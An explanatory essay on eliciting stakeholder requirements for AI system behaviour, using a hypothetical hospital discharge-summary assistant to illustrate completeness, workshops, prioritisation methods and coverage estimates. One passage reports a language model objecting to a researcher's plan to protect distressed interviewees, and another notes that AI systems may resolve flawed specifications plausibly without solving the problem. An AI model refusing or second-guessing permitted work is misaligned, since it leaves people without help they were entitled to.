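# Eliciting stakeholder requirements for AI system behaviour, and the norms that elicitation misses

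## What is a requirement on an AI system's behaviour, and when is a set of requirements complete?

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that establishes what a system is for, what it should do, how well and under what constraints, and keeps a written record of these requirements as the project changes. This matters because developers can build a system without a mistake and still fail if it solves the wrong problem, as Burkin notes in *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023). For an AI system, the record has to cover behaviour: what the system should write or recommend, what it should refuse, and what it should leave to a person.

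A stakeholder is anyone who uses the system, pays for it, is responsible for it or is affected by it. Elicitation means getting requirements from these people through interviews, workshops, surveys, prototypes or observation. Some of the things they care about seldom come up in meetings because they are tacit norms, unwritten rules of conduct that members of a group follow and expect others to follow.

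A hypothetical hospital wants an AI assistant to draft its discharge summaries, the letters that go out when patients leave hospital. Each summary gives the diagnosis, the treatment, any change in medicines and whatever still needs doing. Ward doctors would check and sign each draft, family doctors would rely on the summary for months afterwards, and patients would take a copy home. All of them are stakeholders, as are the pharmacists who catch errors in the summaries and the managers who are accountable for the errors that get missed.

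### From the world to the specification

People use the word "requirement" for almost any demand on a product, such as a deadline, a weight limit or a choice of programming language. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, narrows it to a condition in the world that the customer wants the system to bring about. Someone who orders a control system for a lift wants the lift to come when a passenger presses the button, and does not care what the controller's memory contains. Jackson's collaborator Pamela Zave goes further, saying that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". In the hospital, one requirement might be that no patient goes on taking a medicine that the ward has stopped, which makes no mention of software.

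A specification describes in writing how the system itself should behave. The assistant can only write words in a draft and has no access to the tablets in a patient's kitchen. A chain of facts about the setting, which requirements engineers call domain assumptions, connects the words to the tablets. Similarly, Jackson's lift controller can only switch a motor and read some sensors. It gets passengers to their floor because the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor starting and halts 8 inches after the motor stops.

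Zave and Jackson turned this picture into a test of when requirements work is over, in a paper of 1997 with the title "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes its five conditions. The customer accepts each requirement, and the requirements together express all the customer's desires for the project. The statements about the setting are true, so far as an informal check can show. The specification covers only actions and states that the system shares with its surroundings, places no constraint on those surroundings and makes no reference to the future. The specification and the domain knowledge do not contradict each other. Finally, a proof shows that

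K, S ⊢ R

where K stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification, R for the requirements, and the sign between them for "entail". Jackson insists that this is an entailment and not an implication. "If K and S hold, then R holds" would be one more claim about the world, which somebody would have to check. The point of the test is that R follows from K and S with no further knowledge of the world at all. The ban on contradiction is there for a technical reason: in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent specification would pass the proof whatever the requirements were.

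In the hospital the argument might look like this.

- R: No patient, after discharge, takes a medicine that the ward has stopped.
- S: Each draft lists every medicine that the record shows as stopped, with the reason, in standard clinical shorthand.
- K1: The record shows every stop, and the ward doctor signs the list as it stands.
- K2: The family doctor reads the summary before the patient's next dose, and tells the patient.
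- K3: A patient who hears from a doctor to stop a medicine stops it.

R follows. But suppose that nobody wrote K2 down, because everyone in the workshop took it for granted that a discharge letter is a letter to the family doctor. At this hospital the summary also appears in an app on the patient's phone on the afternoon of discharge, three days before the family doctor opens it. The patient finds the line "ACEi held, AKI". A doctor would understand that the ward had stopped a type of blood-pressure drug because of sudden kidney damage. But the patient knows the drug as ramipril, has a box of it at home, and takes a tablet the next morning, so the requirement fails even though the draft meets every written rule.

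The hospital can fix the argument in two ways. It can change the specification so that each draft opens with a plain list of what to stop taking, but this adds the assumption that patients read the list and know the language. Or it can change the world, for instance by having a pharmacist go through the tablets with each patient before they leave. Burkin gives a similar example, a program that schedules meetings. The program can wait for replies if people answer requests for their free dates promptly, but if nobody can justify that assumption, it needs an additional requirement, such as automatic reminders.

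Engineers know this kind of failure well. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde describes a car whose software releases the handbrake when it infers from a rise in engine speed that the driver wants to set off. Air conditioning also raises engine speed, so on a hot day the brake could come off when the driver doesn't want to move. He also describes a real incident in which an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain. He thinks it may have come from an implicit assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, but on a wet runway a plane can slide without its wheels turning. Van Lamsweerde also distinguishes assumptions about what people will do, such as K2 and K3, because no machine can enforce them. Someone has to write a procedure and make sure people follow it.

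### What drops out on the way

In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the text of a keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) describes where this sort of knowledge is lost. She distinguishes the actual need, in its full context, from the requirement that stands in for it, and both of these from the system and its components, each of which has a specification. The requirement leaves out opinions that some stakeholders are unwilling to voice, cultural norms that people hold but may be unable to explain to a developer, and much of what experts know beyond their handbooks.

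A requirement can also be mistranslated when it is turned into a specification. Shaw gives the example, simplified from one that Nancy Leveson published in 1986, of a chemical reactor controlled by a computer. If a fault occurred, the computer was to leave all "controlled variables" as they were. The system engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the phrase to mean values in the software, such as the setting of the valve that let in the catalyst. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, and the reactor overheated. Jackson tells a related story about the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, where a light on the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the light showed only whether current was reaching the electromagnet that worked the valve. Misunderstanding the word "stopped" could cause similar harm in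 the hospital, since a kidney specialist may mean "until the blood tests recover" and a developer may take it to mean "for good".

Shaw argues that further knowledge is lost with AI systems because language models learn from records, which hold only faint traces of tacit knowledge. She calls these traces "digital shadows". She supports this with well-chosen cases and an analogy with Plato's cave. Her account of where to look for gaps is persuasive, but she does not try to measure how much is missing, so the size of the gaps in any given project remains an open question.

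### Coverage and completeness

Coverage is the percentage of requirements the process recorded, out of all those stakeholders could have stated. If the hospital's stakeholders could have stated sixty requirements and forty-five were recorded in the workshop, coverage is 75 percent. A specification is complete if, together with its domain assumptions, it determines which behaviour is acceptable in every situation the system meets.

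Suppose the workshop records all sixty requirements. A patient then leaves for a nursing home, where a nurse gives out medicines from a chart. The assistant's draft summary opens with the plain list of stopped medicines that the workshop asked for. The nurse, who is short of time, takes it for the full list of changes and misses a new dose further down. None of the sixty requirements settles whether the assistant should have written a different summary for this patient, because nobody in the workshop had a nursing home in mind. A set of requirements can therefore include everything people could have said beforehand and still not cover situations the system meets later. Conversely, a single rule such as "copy the ward notes in full and add nothing" would settle nearly every case without satisfying any of the stakeholders.

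Zave and Jackson's test needs both halves because the proof alone is easy to pass with a short list of requirements. Jureta points out that with no requirements at all, any specification consistent with the facts counts as a solution. R must therefore also express all the customer's desires. This condition is broader than coverage, since people can want things they cannot state.

Other definitions have the same difficulty. *Improving Requirements Completeness* (2023) distinguishes internal from external completeness. Requirements are internally complete if they include everything that can be deduced from them, and externally complete if they include everything that outside sources, including stakeholders, suggest. External completeness is always relative, because the sources may have gaps and the team may not know of every source. Under the older IEEE standard, as Burkin summarises it, a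 complete requirements document contains all significant requirements, responses to all inputs and definitions of all terms. A team can check the definitions by reading the document, but it would need to know what is missing to check that it has every significant requirement.

Strict completeness is probably unattainable. Jackson observes that any general statement about the world may have an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025) describes a "completeness fallacy" and argues that completeness will be partial but should be sufficient, in a document that stakeholders accept as the place to look for answers about the product. Shaw also proposes that engineers treat specifications as incomplete and open to extension, and record the source of each property's value and their confidence in it. What counts as sufficient then depends on how serious a gap would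 be. For example, a hospital needs a rule on allergies but can do without one on how to abbreviate "physiotherapy".

### When the behaviour is learned

Jackson could treat the computer as the orderly part of the problem, because its manual defines what each instruction does and a key press either happened or did not. With a machine-learning system, that part is disorderly too, because the system's behaviour comes from training on examples and nobody writes the rule that maps input to output.

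*Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2021) describes a sensor that learns to detect electric arcs in a switchboard so that a breaker can cut the power in time. Its developers train and test it on the arcs they know about. If the components age, or someone fits an identical sensor to a switchboard with different loads, nobody can guarantee that it will still work. By choosing the data, the developers have fixed the setting in which the sensor can perform. In Zave and Jackson's terms, they have made domain assumptions, perhaps without writing them down. Heyn and colleagues also note that teams state requirements for such components as a level of accuracy. An object detector can reach its target and still miss some objects and report others that are not there. Even a guarantee of 99 percent accuracy does not ensure a correct result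 in any single case, such as that of a patient going home today. Van Lamsweerde had already noted that it is much harder to argue from specification to requirement when the requirement takes the form "in at least X percent of cases".

Unlike the sensor, which does one narrow task, an assistant built on a language model takes in whatever a ward writes, from dictated notes and laboratory results to a relative's phone message, in any combination, and no team can list the inputs in advance. The specification may also take a different form, such as a list of principles ("write so that the patient knows what to do tomorrow"), like the long documents some AI developers publish about how their models should behave. It may instead be a set of criteria for grading drafts, or two hundred old summaries that senior doctors consider good. A person or a model still has to work out what the principle means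 for a patient with dementia, how many marks for brevity make up for one lost on accuracy, or which features made the two hundred summaries good.

Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, argue that the danger now lies in the specification. They write about AI systems that generate software from a written description, but their argument also applies to requirements on an AI system's own behaviour. An experienced programmer who finds a contradictory requirement may ask what was meant, whereas an AI system may settle the ambiguity itself by producing something plausible that fits the flawed text. The result can meet the specification without solving the problem. They also claim that language models do not infer an organisation's implicit aims, but this is too sweeping to accept without experiments that test how much models infer beyond the written text.

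### Three kinds of requirement that tend to go missing

A tacit norm is missing from R. Suppose that on the hospital's wards, a doctor always tells patients about a suspected cancer in person before they read about it. Staff who would be appalled by a breach of this rule may never think to list it. A draft with the line "mass in left lung, urgent referral" could then reach a patient's phone before a doctor has spoken to them, and still meet every requirement the staff did list.

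In a value trade-off, stakeholders may have stated everything they want, but they cannot all have it. The family doctor wants the summary to record how much a patient drinks, because it affects what is safe to prescribe. The patient, whose daughter opens her post, does not want it there. Zave and Jackson's test does not help the team choose a specification because, as Jureta shows, it only sorts specifications into those that pass and those that fail. Once some requirements are desirable rather than mandatory, the team has to compare specifications, so it needs to know how much of one good the stakeholders would give up for another.

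Rare failures often come from an assumption in K that almost always holds. For example, the assistant takes allergies from the patient's record, on the assumption that the record is right. Then an unconscious woman arrives without papers, and staff open a temporary file. Two days later someone learns her name and links the temporary file to her old one, but the penicillin allergy in the old file does not carry across. The assistant's draft reads "no known allergies". Any doctor at the workshop would have agreed that the record must be right, but few would have thought of the temporary file.

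## How does a workshop turn stakeholders' views into a ranked specification?

A facilitated workshop brings several stakeholder groups together under a neutral leader, who takes them through an agenda until they agree on a ranked list of requirements. The format comes from Joint Application Design (JAD), which IBM staff developed in the 1970s. By one account, Arnie Lind of IBM Canada invented it in 1974 and first tried it on software for an emergency room in Saskatchewan. Programmers at the time spent months learning other people's jobs before they wrote anything. Lind instead had a group of mainly nurses and administrators design the application in a one-week seminar. *Joint Application Development (JAD)* credits Chuck Morris of IBM with starting JAD in 1977 and reports that many companies were running such workshops by the late 1980s.

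Scandinavia had its own tradition, participatory design. *Participatory Design versus Joint Application Design* (Carmel, Whitaker and George, 1992) describes joint application design (JAD) as relying on structured meetings with a facilitator, while participatory design stresses the social context of the workplace and has workers and designers develop the system together. Workshops on AI systems borrow from both traditions.

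### From the invitation to the sign-off

The hospital that wants an AI assistant to draft its discharge summaries would first need a sponsor senior enough to enforce decisions, such as the medical director. The sponsor and the facilitator then choose participants. Zowghi and Coulin, in *Requirements Elicitation*, a survey of techniques, point out that whoever pays for a system is usually its most visible stakeholder, although its users may matter more. The hospital might invite ten people: two ward doctors, a day nurse, a night nurse, a pharmacist, two family doctors, a patient, a records manager and a lawyer. JAD adds a scribe, who writes down what the group decides, and observers from the development team, who sit silently behind the participants.

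Next, in JAD, the facilitator and the project manager draft a "straw man", a preliminary design for the participants to criticise, and brief everyone one to five days ahead with a document of eight to twelve pages. Workshops on AI often involve less preparation. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a 90-minute session inside a company in November 2025 on how to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Participants received an information sheet three days before. At the start of the session, a researcher explained the Act and presented 14 requirements that the organisers had already identified, so that everyone would use the same terms. This let the group spend its time on strategies and priorities, but the participants had not drawn up the requirements themselves.

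The agenda has to allow time for participants who do not know each other's work. JAD practitioners recommended at least three days for a project's first workshop, because participants spend most of the first day getting comfortable and the second learning to understand one another. This advice is based on experience rather than measurement, but if it is even roughly right, a 90-minute session is too short for participants to understand one another unless they already work together.

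Participants usually write alone before they talk. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) describes focus groups in which people had five minutes to write their own ideas about transparency in generative AI on virtual sticky notes, then organised the notes as a group. The nominal group technique, an older method, adds a round in which the facilitator takes one idea from each person in turn before any discussion. Both methods help get quiet people's ideas on the list.

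Suppose the night nurse at the hospital writes, "Warn if the night's paper charts aren't in yet." One night a month, the prescribing system shuts down for maintenance, so nurses record the evening's insulin on paper and a clerk types it in at ten the next morning. A patient who leaves for a nursing home at eight takes a summary that shows no insulin for the previous evening. The nursing home gives another dose, and the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low.

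The group then sorts the notes, merges duplicates and names each cluster. These choices can change the result. If the group files the nurse's note under "accurate list of medicines", her warning may get into the specification because that heading is popular, or it may be lost because nobody writes a separate rule for it. Splitting a popular item can also lower its ranking, since its supporters must then divide their votes.

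The stakeholders then negotiate. Zowghi and Coulin consider conflict between stakeholders inevitable, and expect the analyst to mediate and look for a compromise. Suppose the family doctors want the reason for every change to a patient's medicines, and the ward doctors want a summary they can check in two minutes. The facilitator might get them to agree that the summary will give reasons only for stopped medicines. Issues the group cannot settle in the workshop go on a separate list, each with a named person to follow it up.

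After the ranking, someone writes the specification, turning each requirement, such as "Family doctors mustn't miss a stopped medicine", into a rule for drafts and recording the domain assumptions behind it. Zowghi and Coulin describe the usual product as plain text with simple diagrams, plus each requirement's source, priority and rationale. The participants check it and the sponsor signs it, sometimes as the basis of a contract. They also note that elicitation often ends because of limits on time and cost, whether or not the requirements are complete.

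### Ranking the list

A team can rarely build and test everything at once, so it has to decide what comes first. The quickest method is to sort items into must, should, could and won't, where "won't" means not in this version. Each participant puts every item in a category, and the group adopts the category with the most votes for each item. But people call nearly everything a must. According to lecture slides from Lero (2015), the Irish software research centre, a similar scheme with three levels usually puts 85 percent of items in the top level, 10 percent in the middle and 5 percent at the bottom. At that rate, a team with twelve items would have about ten musts, and if it had room for only six, it would still have to choose among them. A facilitator can cap the number of musts, but the categories still give only an order, not how much more a must matters than a should.

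*Evaluating the Practical Use of Different Measurement* separates such ordinal methods from methods on a ratio scale, which also show how much more important one requirement is than another. The simplest ratio-scale method, which Riņķevičs and Torkar (2012) call cumulative voting in *Equality in cumulative voting*, gives each participant 100 points to distribute. An item's share is its total divided by all the points handed out, which is 100 times the number of participants. An item with 200 points counts twice as much as one with 100. One objection, raised in the slides from Lero, is that points ignore cost, since some requirements are much cheaper to meet than others. Dot voting is cruder, because it shows how many people picked a feature but not how much any of them cared about it. In the transparency focus groups, each person had one minute to place up to seven dots on the features that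 mattered most to them.

Pairwise comparison takes longer. In Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process, a general decision-making method, people compare two items at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other. For example, a group might compare a plain list of stopped medicines (A), the name of whoever must follow up each outstanding test result (B) and a one-page limit (C). They might judge A three times as important as B, B twice as important as C, and A five times as important as C.

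| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |

The columns add up to 1.53, 4.5 and 8. Dividing each number by the total of its column, and then averaging along each row, gives weights of 0.65 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.12 for C. (Saaty's full method takes the weights from the principal eigenvector of the table, and the averages come very close to it.)

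The comparisons overlap, so the facilitator can check them against each other. If A is three times as important as B and B is twice as important as C, A should be six times as important as C, but the group said five. The method measures this inconsistency with the table's largest eigenvalue, λ, which equals the number of items, n, when the answers are perfectly consistent. The inconsistency is (λ − n)/(n − 1), and dividing it by the average value for random answers (0.58 for three items) gives a consistency ratio. Here the ratio is about 0.003, far below the usual limit of 0.1. If the group had said that C was three times as important as A, the ratio would have been about 0.86, and the facilitator would have had to ask again.

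Comparing n items in pairs takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so twelve items need 66, and twice that if the group compares cost as well as value. Karlsson, Wohlin and Regnell, in *An evaluation of methods for prioritizing software requirements*, report that the process was demanding in an industrial project but worth the effort, because it gave reliable results, spread knowledge and created consensus. The consistency check detects contradictory answers, but it can't detect that people lack relevant knowledge. Nine people who have never heard of the paper charts can rank the nurse's warning lower in every comparison and still be perfectly consistent.

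### The night nurse's forty points

In this invented example, each of the ten participants at the hospital distributes 100 points over twelve items. They agree that an item goes into the first version if it gets more than an equal share of the points (1,000 divided by 12, or about 83). The last column shows a different ranking, based on the number of failures an item would prevent each year multiplied by the harm from one failure. The harm is 1 for an extra phone call, 50 for an illness that a doctor can treat at home, and 1,000 for a life-threatening emergency.

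| Item | Points | Failures a year × harm of each |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list of stopped medicines | 165 | 60 × 50 = 3,000 |
| Name of who chases each test result | 140 | 40 × 50 = 2,000 |
| One-page limit | 130 | 500 × 1 = 500 |
| Same headings as the old form | 105 | 300 × 1 = 300 |
| Draft ready within a minute | 95 | 200 × 1 = 200 |
| Dates of follow-up appointments | 85 | 15 × 50 = 750 |
| Wording that patients understand | 75 | 20 × 50 = 1,000 |
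| Reason for each new medicine | 55 | 350 × 1 = 350 |
| Ward's phone number | 45 | 150 × 1 = 150 |
| Warning about missing paper charts | 40 | 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 |
| Translation for patients who need it | 35 | 12 × 50 = 600 |
| Hospital's house spelling | 30 | 10 × 1 = 10 |

The night nurse gives her warning 40 points and nobody else gives it any, so it comes tenth, below the ward's phone number, and falls outside the cutoff. The other nine people voted reasonably. They gave their points to problems they had met, and ward doctors see overlong letters every day. The total reflects how many people share a concern and how strongly they feel about it, so the severity of a problem counts only as far as the voters know about it.

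The nurse could have saved the warning by giving it all 100 of her points, but she would then have had no say on anything else. One person can do this only when there are fewer participants than items, because the equal share is 100 times the number of participants divided by the number of items. With twenty participants and twelve items, the equal share is about 167 points, which is more than any one person has to give.

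In a ranking by severity and frequency, the warning comes first. If there is room for six items, patient wording and translation are also included, and the one-page limit, the old headings and the one-minute draft drop out. But this ranking depends on the nurse's figure of four failures a year, which the group has to believe or check, and on the harm weights, which are a value judgement. If the group counts a life-threatening emergency as 100 instead of 1,000, the warning scores 400, comes seventh and is left out again. It therefore seems safer to keep every item that could prevent a death or a grave injury out of the vote and decide on those items separately, though this only helps with hazards that somebody has put on the list.

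### What AI projects have changed

Some recent AI projects still hold workshops but change the material that participants bring. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) studied researchers who used language models as research assistants. Two weeks before the workshops, they sent the twelve participants a digital diary. Whenever a model's answer did not fit the situation, participants were to note what they had asked for, where the answer went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended. The participants then met in four workshops of about three hours each. They shared two entries apiece, reflected alone on what had been at stake, grouped the cases together and chose one kind of misalignment to work on. The organisers defined "value" but provided no list of values, to avoid suggesting answers.

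The diary entries were concrete. One participant asked in general terms about movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another asked how to protect interviewees from distress and received a reply from the model objecting that leaving out people in the middle of a mental health crisis did not fit a study of lived experience. One group explicitly named a trade-off between reliability and sustainability. Incidents like these are probably easier to discuss than abstract principles, but Arzberger and colleagues ran no workshop without a diary for comparison. A two-week diary would also probably miss something that happens one night a month. The researchers recruited through their own academic networks and grouped people from similar disciplines, which helps conversation but may hide conflict. They aimed to imagine new ways of steering a model, and the groups did not write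 a ranked specification.

The Netherlands Police used a series of interviews instead of a meeting. *Requirements Elicitation for Prototype-driven AI Engineering* (van Vliet, Westerkamp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called PRE4AIM and its trial on Police2Report, a prototype that writes police reports from transcripts of audio recordings. The researchers held nine semi-structured interviews with ten people, including an interrogator, software architects, a legal adviser, an ethics adviser and an AI safety expert. The interview protocol included a demonstration of the prototype, partly to keep expectations realistic.

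The interviews had three phases. The first, with people responsible for the system's value to the organisation, produced 23 requirements: nine functions, four on performance, eight on other qualities and two constraints. Van Vliet and colleagues carried 18 of these into the later phases. In the second phase, other stakeholders looked for obstacles and opportunities, and in the third they looked for solutions. One early requirement was that users should control the output. Later interviewees added that people who rely on such software may lose skill or grow lazy, and then proposed that users correct the text as part of quality control. The interviews also revealed two barriers to the project. Nobody knew whether the reports would be valid further along the legal chain, and the prototype sent data to third parties, which the police did not allow.

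Separate interviews mean that junior participants don't have to contradict senior ones face to face, but also that participants don't have to negotiate with each other. The interviewees included no suspects, witnesses or defence lawyers, although a wrong report could harm any of them. The study covers one project and one round, and van Vliet and colleagues suggest that its success may be partly due to how knowledgeable their participants were.

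AI can also help with the write-up. *Collaborative and AI-Supported Requirements Elicitation* (Salgado Neto, Araujo and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared four ways of producing a requirements document for a fictitious, non-AI room-booking system. Three software professionals produced the first document without AI. For the second, another three held their discussion on an online platform, where a language model wrote the document from their contributions. For the third, a researcher gave a model only the scenario. For the fourth, a model received the transcript of the first group's discussion. Two specialists then rated the documents.

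| Document | Completeness | Clarity | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group without AI | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Group discussion, written up by AI | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| AI with the scenario only | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| AI with the first group's transcript | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The first and last rows are the most informative to compare because they come from the same conversation. The first group apparently said more than they managed to write down in an orderly way, which suggests that workshops lose material at the write-up. Salgado Neto and colleagues rightly present their figures as descriptive, since they had one document per method and only two raters. A model given no discussion scored 4.0 for completeness, above the human group's 3.5, so a document can look complete to a specialist without containing anything a stakeholder said. Both groups also worked from the same written scenario,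 and no participant had private knowledge like the night nurse's, so the experiment could not show whether a model would keep such knowledge or drop it.

*REConnect* (2025) proposes a safeguard against this, in which AI summarises what stakeholders have said and the stakeholders then meet in a workshop to challenge the summary and name missing perspectives. People still decide what becomes a requirement. At the hospital, this would give the nurse a chance to notice that her warning had turned into "ensure medicines data is accurate".

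Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose a way to turn stakeholders' loose concerns into things an evaluator can measure. The team first collects concerns through interviews, workshops, surveys and documents. It then groups them under defined concepts, such as over-reliance, and works out how the system's behaviour could lead to the outcomes people worry about. Finally, the team writes a Context Brief describing the stakeholders, the workflow, the constraints and norms, these causal paths and the remaining uncertainties. It also records which questions can be tested on a computer and which need observation in the workplace.

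Holmes and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical publicly owned rail operator of 1,000 employees that plans to use AI to help hire controllers. The system ranks applicants, and staff can question a chatbot about them. A manager's question, "Is the tool shifting liability to our frontline workers?", becomes the concept of accountability. According to the sample brief, recruiters work under time pressure and have begun to trust the top-ranked candidates by default. Nobody yet knows how often recruiters overrule the ranking, or whether anyone records it when they do. In Zave and Jackson's terms, much of this consists of domain assumptions, which an ordinary ranked list leaves out. Holmes and colleagues say that the hypothetical case cannot replace evidence from a real deployment, and warn that a company's politics, incentives and culture limit what people will say and what anyone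 records.

### When the experts do not have the answer

A workshop with the right people can still fall short because the knowledge it needs does not exist yet. The SAMS research project, whose team described its experience in 2018, aimed to detect early signs of dementia from how people use their computers. The team hoped clinical experts could supply a causal model linking behaviour, such as repeated mistakes with files, to failing memory or attention, and linking those problems to the disease.

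Six experts met four project members for half a day in December 2014. They agreed on a list of cognitive terms, but this took work because cognitive psychologists and medical researchers use words such as "attention" and "executive function" (roughly, planning and control) in slightly different ways. The group then tried to link these terms to computer activities, but made no progress in the time available. The worksheet was too long, and the experts knew little about logs of mouse and keyboard use. When the facilitators wrote a possible consensus on a flip chart, they often provoked more disagreement.

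For a second workshop, in February 2015, the team simplified the task. Five of the experts, in two groups, sorted 68 cards describing errors into four stages of severity. The facilitators found that the groups gave different answers because one was asking whether an error pointed to only one impairment, while the other was asking how strongly it pointed to any impairment. Once the groups saw this, they could agree. In a questionnaire afterwards, respondents all agreed that four behaviours strongly indicated impairment, including opening several wrong folders before finding the right document.

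The resulting partial model included useful advice for the developers on what to look for, such as changes within one person over time, but no rule for getting from behaviour to diagnosis. The team later logged 33 older people's computer use over nine months and found no consistent pattern, because each person's behaviour varied so much from week to week for ordinary reasons. A better facilitator could have saved some hours in the first workshop, but could not have elicited a diagnostic model, because none of the experts had one.

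Still, SAMS shows two strengths of workshops. The experts built a shared vocabulary and discovered that they had been answering different questions, which separate interviews might never have revealed. At the hospital, a kidney specialist and a developer at the same table could discover in a minute that they meant different things by "stopped".

Workshops also give a specification legitimacy. Zowghi and Coulin value group work because it involves stakeholders directly and commits them to the result. Supporters of JAD say that users in the Saskatchewan emergency room adopted the software at once because they had designed it. The drawback of this legitimacy is that a signed list may convince the nine people who never heard of the paper charts that they have dealt with medicines, and make it harder for the nurse to reopen the subject.

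### Rank and speaking time

A group's list depends on who talks. Zowghi and Coulin warn that strong personalities can dominate a session, and that group work is poorly suited to highly political situations, because it relies on people feeling able to speak openly. They draw on experience and the literature and give no measurements, but a workshop leaves each person little time to speak. If the introduction and the vote take 30 minutes of a 90-minute workshop, ten people have six minutes each. If two senior doctors talk for half of the remaining hour, the other eight have less than four minutes each, and the night nurse needs a good part of hers to explain the maintenance shutdown.

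Some remedies take little effort. The facilitator can collect ideas in writing first, call on the most junior person before the most senior, and ask the medical director to open the meeting and then leave. Voting should be private, so that nobody waits to see where a consultant puts their points. The Delphi method, which SAMS adapted, goes further by having experts answer separately, see one another's answers without names, and then revise their own and give reasons.

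A facilitator can also look at how the points are spread before announcing the totals. An item can total 40 points because one person gave it all 40 and nine others gave it none, or because all ten gave it four. In the first case, that person may know something the others don't. The facilitator could give them two minutes to explain, then let everyone vote again. At the hospital, the nurse would describe the patient who leaves at eight, and the pharmacist would probably move some points.

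None of this helps if the night nurse is not there. A workshop at ten in the morning is in the middle of her sleep, and the manager choosing participants may invite a day nurse to speak for both shifts. The facilitator would do better to visit the ward one night beforehand, write down the night staff's items and put them on the wall with everyone else's.

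## How much of what stakeholders could say does elicitation collect?

A workshop team can count the requirements it has recorded, but to work out its coverage it also needs to know how many stakeholders could have stated, and no project has a complete list. Companies that interview customers before designing a product have the same problem. In *The Voice of the Customer* (1991 working paper, published in a journal in 1993), Griffin and Hauser found a way to estimate the missing number. They studied a complex piece of office equipment and portable food carriers, such as coolers and picnic baskets. The percentages from these products may not carry over to an AI project, but the method works wherever somebody records who said what.

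Griffin and Hauser worked within Quality Function Deployment, a Japanese product development method that starts from a list of customer needs. A need here is a benefit in the customer's own words, such as text that is easy to read, and does not specify a technical solution, such as a larger monitor. Discussions with customers usually produce 200 to 400 needs for one product, so the lists are much more detailed than the twelve items the hospital ranked.

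### Do groups think of more than individuals?

For the office equipment, a market research firm held nine one-hour interviews and eight two-hour focus groups. Six professionals analysed all the material and drew up a combined list of 230 needs. Two analysts then checked which needs had come up in each session. The figures below are averages over every possible combination of sessions.

| Sessions | Share of the 230 needs |
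|---|---|
| One interview | 33% |
| Two interviews | 51% |
| Four interviews | 72% |
| One focus group | 50% |
| Two focus groups | 67% |

In this comparison, two hours of group discussion produced almost the same number of needs as two hours of interviews. If the members had built on each other's ideas, as people who favour focus groups expect, the groups should have produced more. The groups also took far more of the customers' time. A two-hour group of six to eight people takes 12 to 16 person-hours, compared with two for a pair of interviews, and in a group of eight each person speaks for only about 15 minutes.

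This result comes from one product and one research firm, but it is worrying for short workshops. If an hour of talk produces about the same number of needs however many people are in the room, a 90-minute workshop with an hour of discussion may bring out little more than an hour-long interview with one person. Having participants write alone before the discussion helps, because ten people writing for five minutes produce 50 person-minutes of material. Workshops also let people negotiate and agree on what words mean, which Griffin and Hauser did not measure.

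### A formula for what is missing

For the food carriers, Griffin and Hauser interviewed 30 potential customers and identified 220 different needs. Of these, 38 came up in only one interview, 43 in two, and 29 in three. The most common need came up in 24. The number of rarely mentioned needs suggests that a thirty-first customer would have added a new one.

To estimate how much elicitation collects, they assume that each need i has a probability pᵢ of coming up in any one interview. The chance that none of n customers mentions it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. If half of all customers would mention a need, it will almost certainly come up within ten interviews. If only one in fifty would, there is a 55 percent chance that it will not come up in thirty interviews.

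Nobody knows the individual probabilities, so the model describes how they vary across needs. It uses a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Griffin and Hauser chose the values that best matched their counts, α = 1.45 and β = 7.64, which describe a list with many rarely mentioned needs and a few popular ones. Averaging (1 − p)ⁿ over this curve gives the share of needs that n interviews miss, and subtracting that from 1 gives the expected coverage:

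C(n) = 1 − [Γ(n + β) Γ(α + β)] / [Γ(n + α + β) Γ(β)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The fraction is easier to calculate by multiplying one ratio for each interview. The first interview misses β/(α + β) of the needs, which is 7.64/9.09, or 84 percent. The second misses (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) of what is left, which is 8.64/10.09, or 86 percent, so two interviews together miss 72 percent and find 28 percent. Each further interview adds 1 to the top and bottom of the ratio, which brings it closer to 1, so each interview finds a smaller share of what remains.

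| Interviews | Expected coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 60 | 96% |

On this estimate, the 220 needs were 90 percent of about 245, so thirty interviews had missed about 25. The curve fits the data closely above twelve interviews and slightly overestimates the share of needs found below that. Griffin and Hauser's rule of thumb, that 20 to 30 interviews find 90 to 95 percent of needs, gives higher percentages than their model for food carriers. For the office equipment, they estimated that the interviews and focus groups together had found 98 percent of needs, counting each group as two interviews. They suggest that interviewers may have become better at probing for new needs in the three years between the studies, but warn that the difference may instead lie in the products.

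That difference makes it risky to apply either curve elsewhere. Six interviews would cover about 56 percent of the needs on the food-carrier curve and about 86 percent on the office-equipment curve, and a hospital can't know beforehand which curve its own would resemble, if either.

### From what people say to what gets written down

A need that comes up in an interview can still be lost if the analyst overlooks it in the transcript. Griffin and Hauser had seven analysts code the food-carrier transcripts: an expert in qualitative research, two students and four engineering teams. Each found between 45 and 68 percent of the needs, with an average of 54 percent. The expert was near the bottom of that range and the engineering teams were near the top. Griffin and Hauser suggest that experts may have fixed ideas of what a need looks like and so miss unexpected ones.

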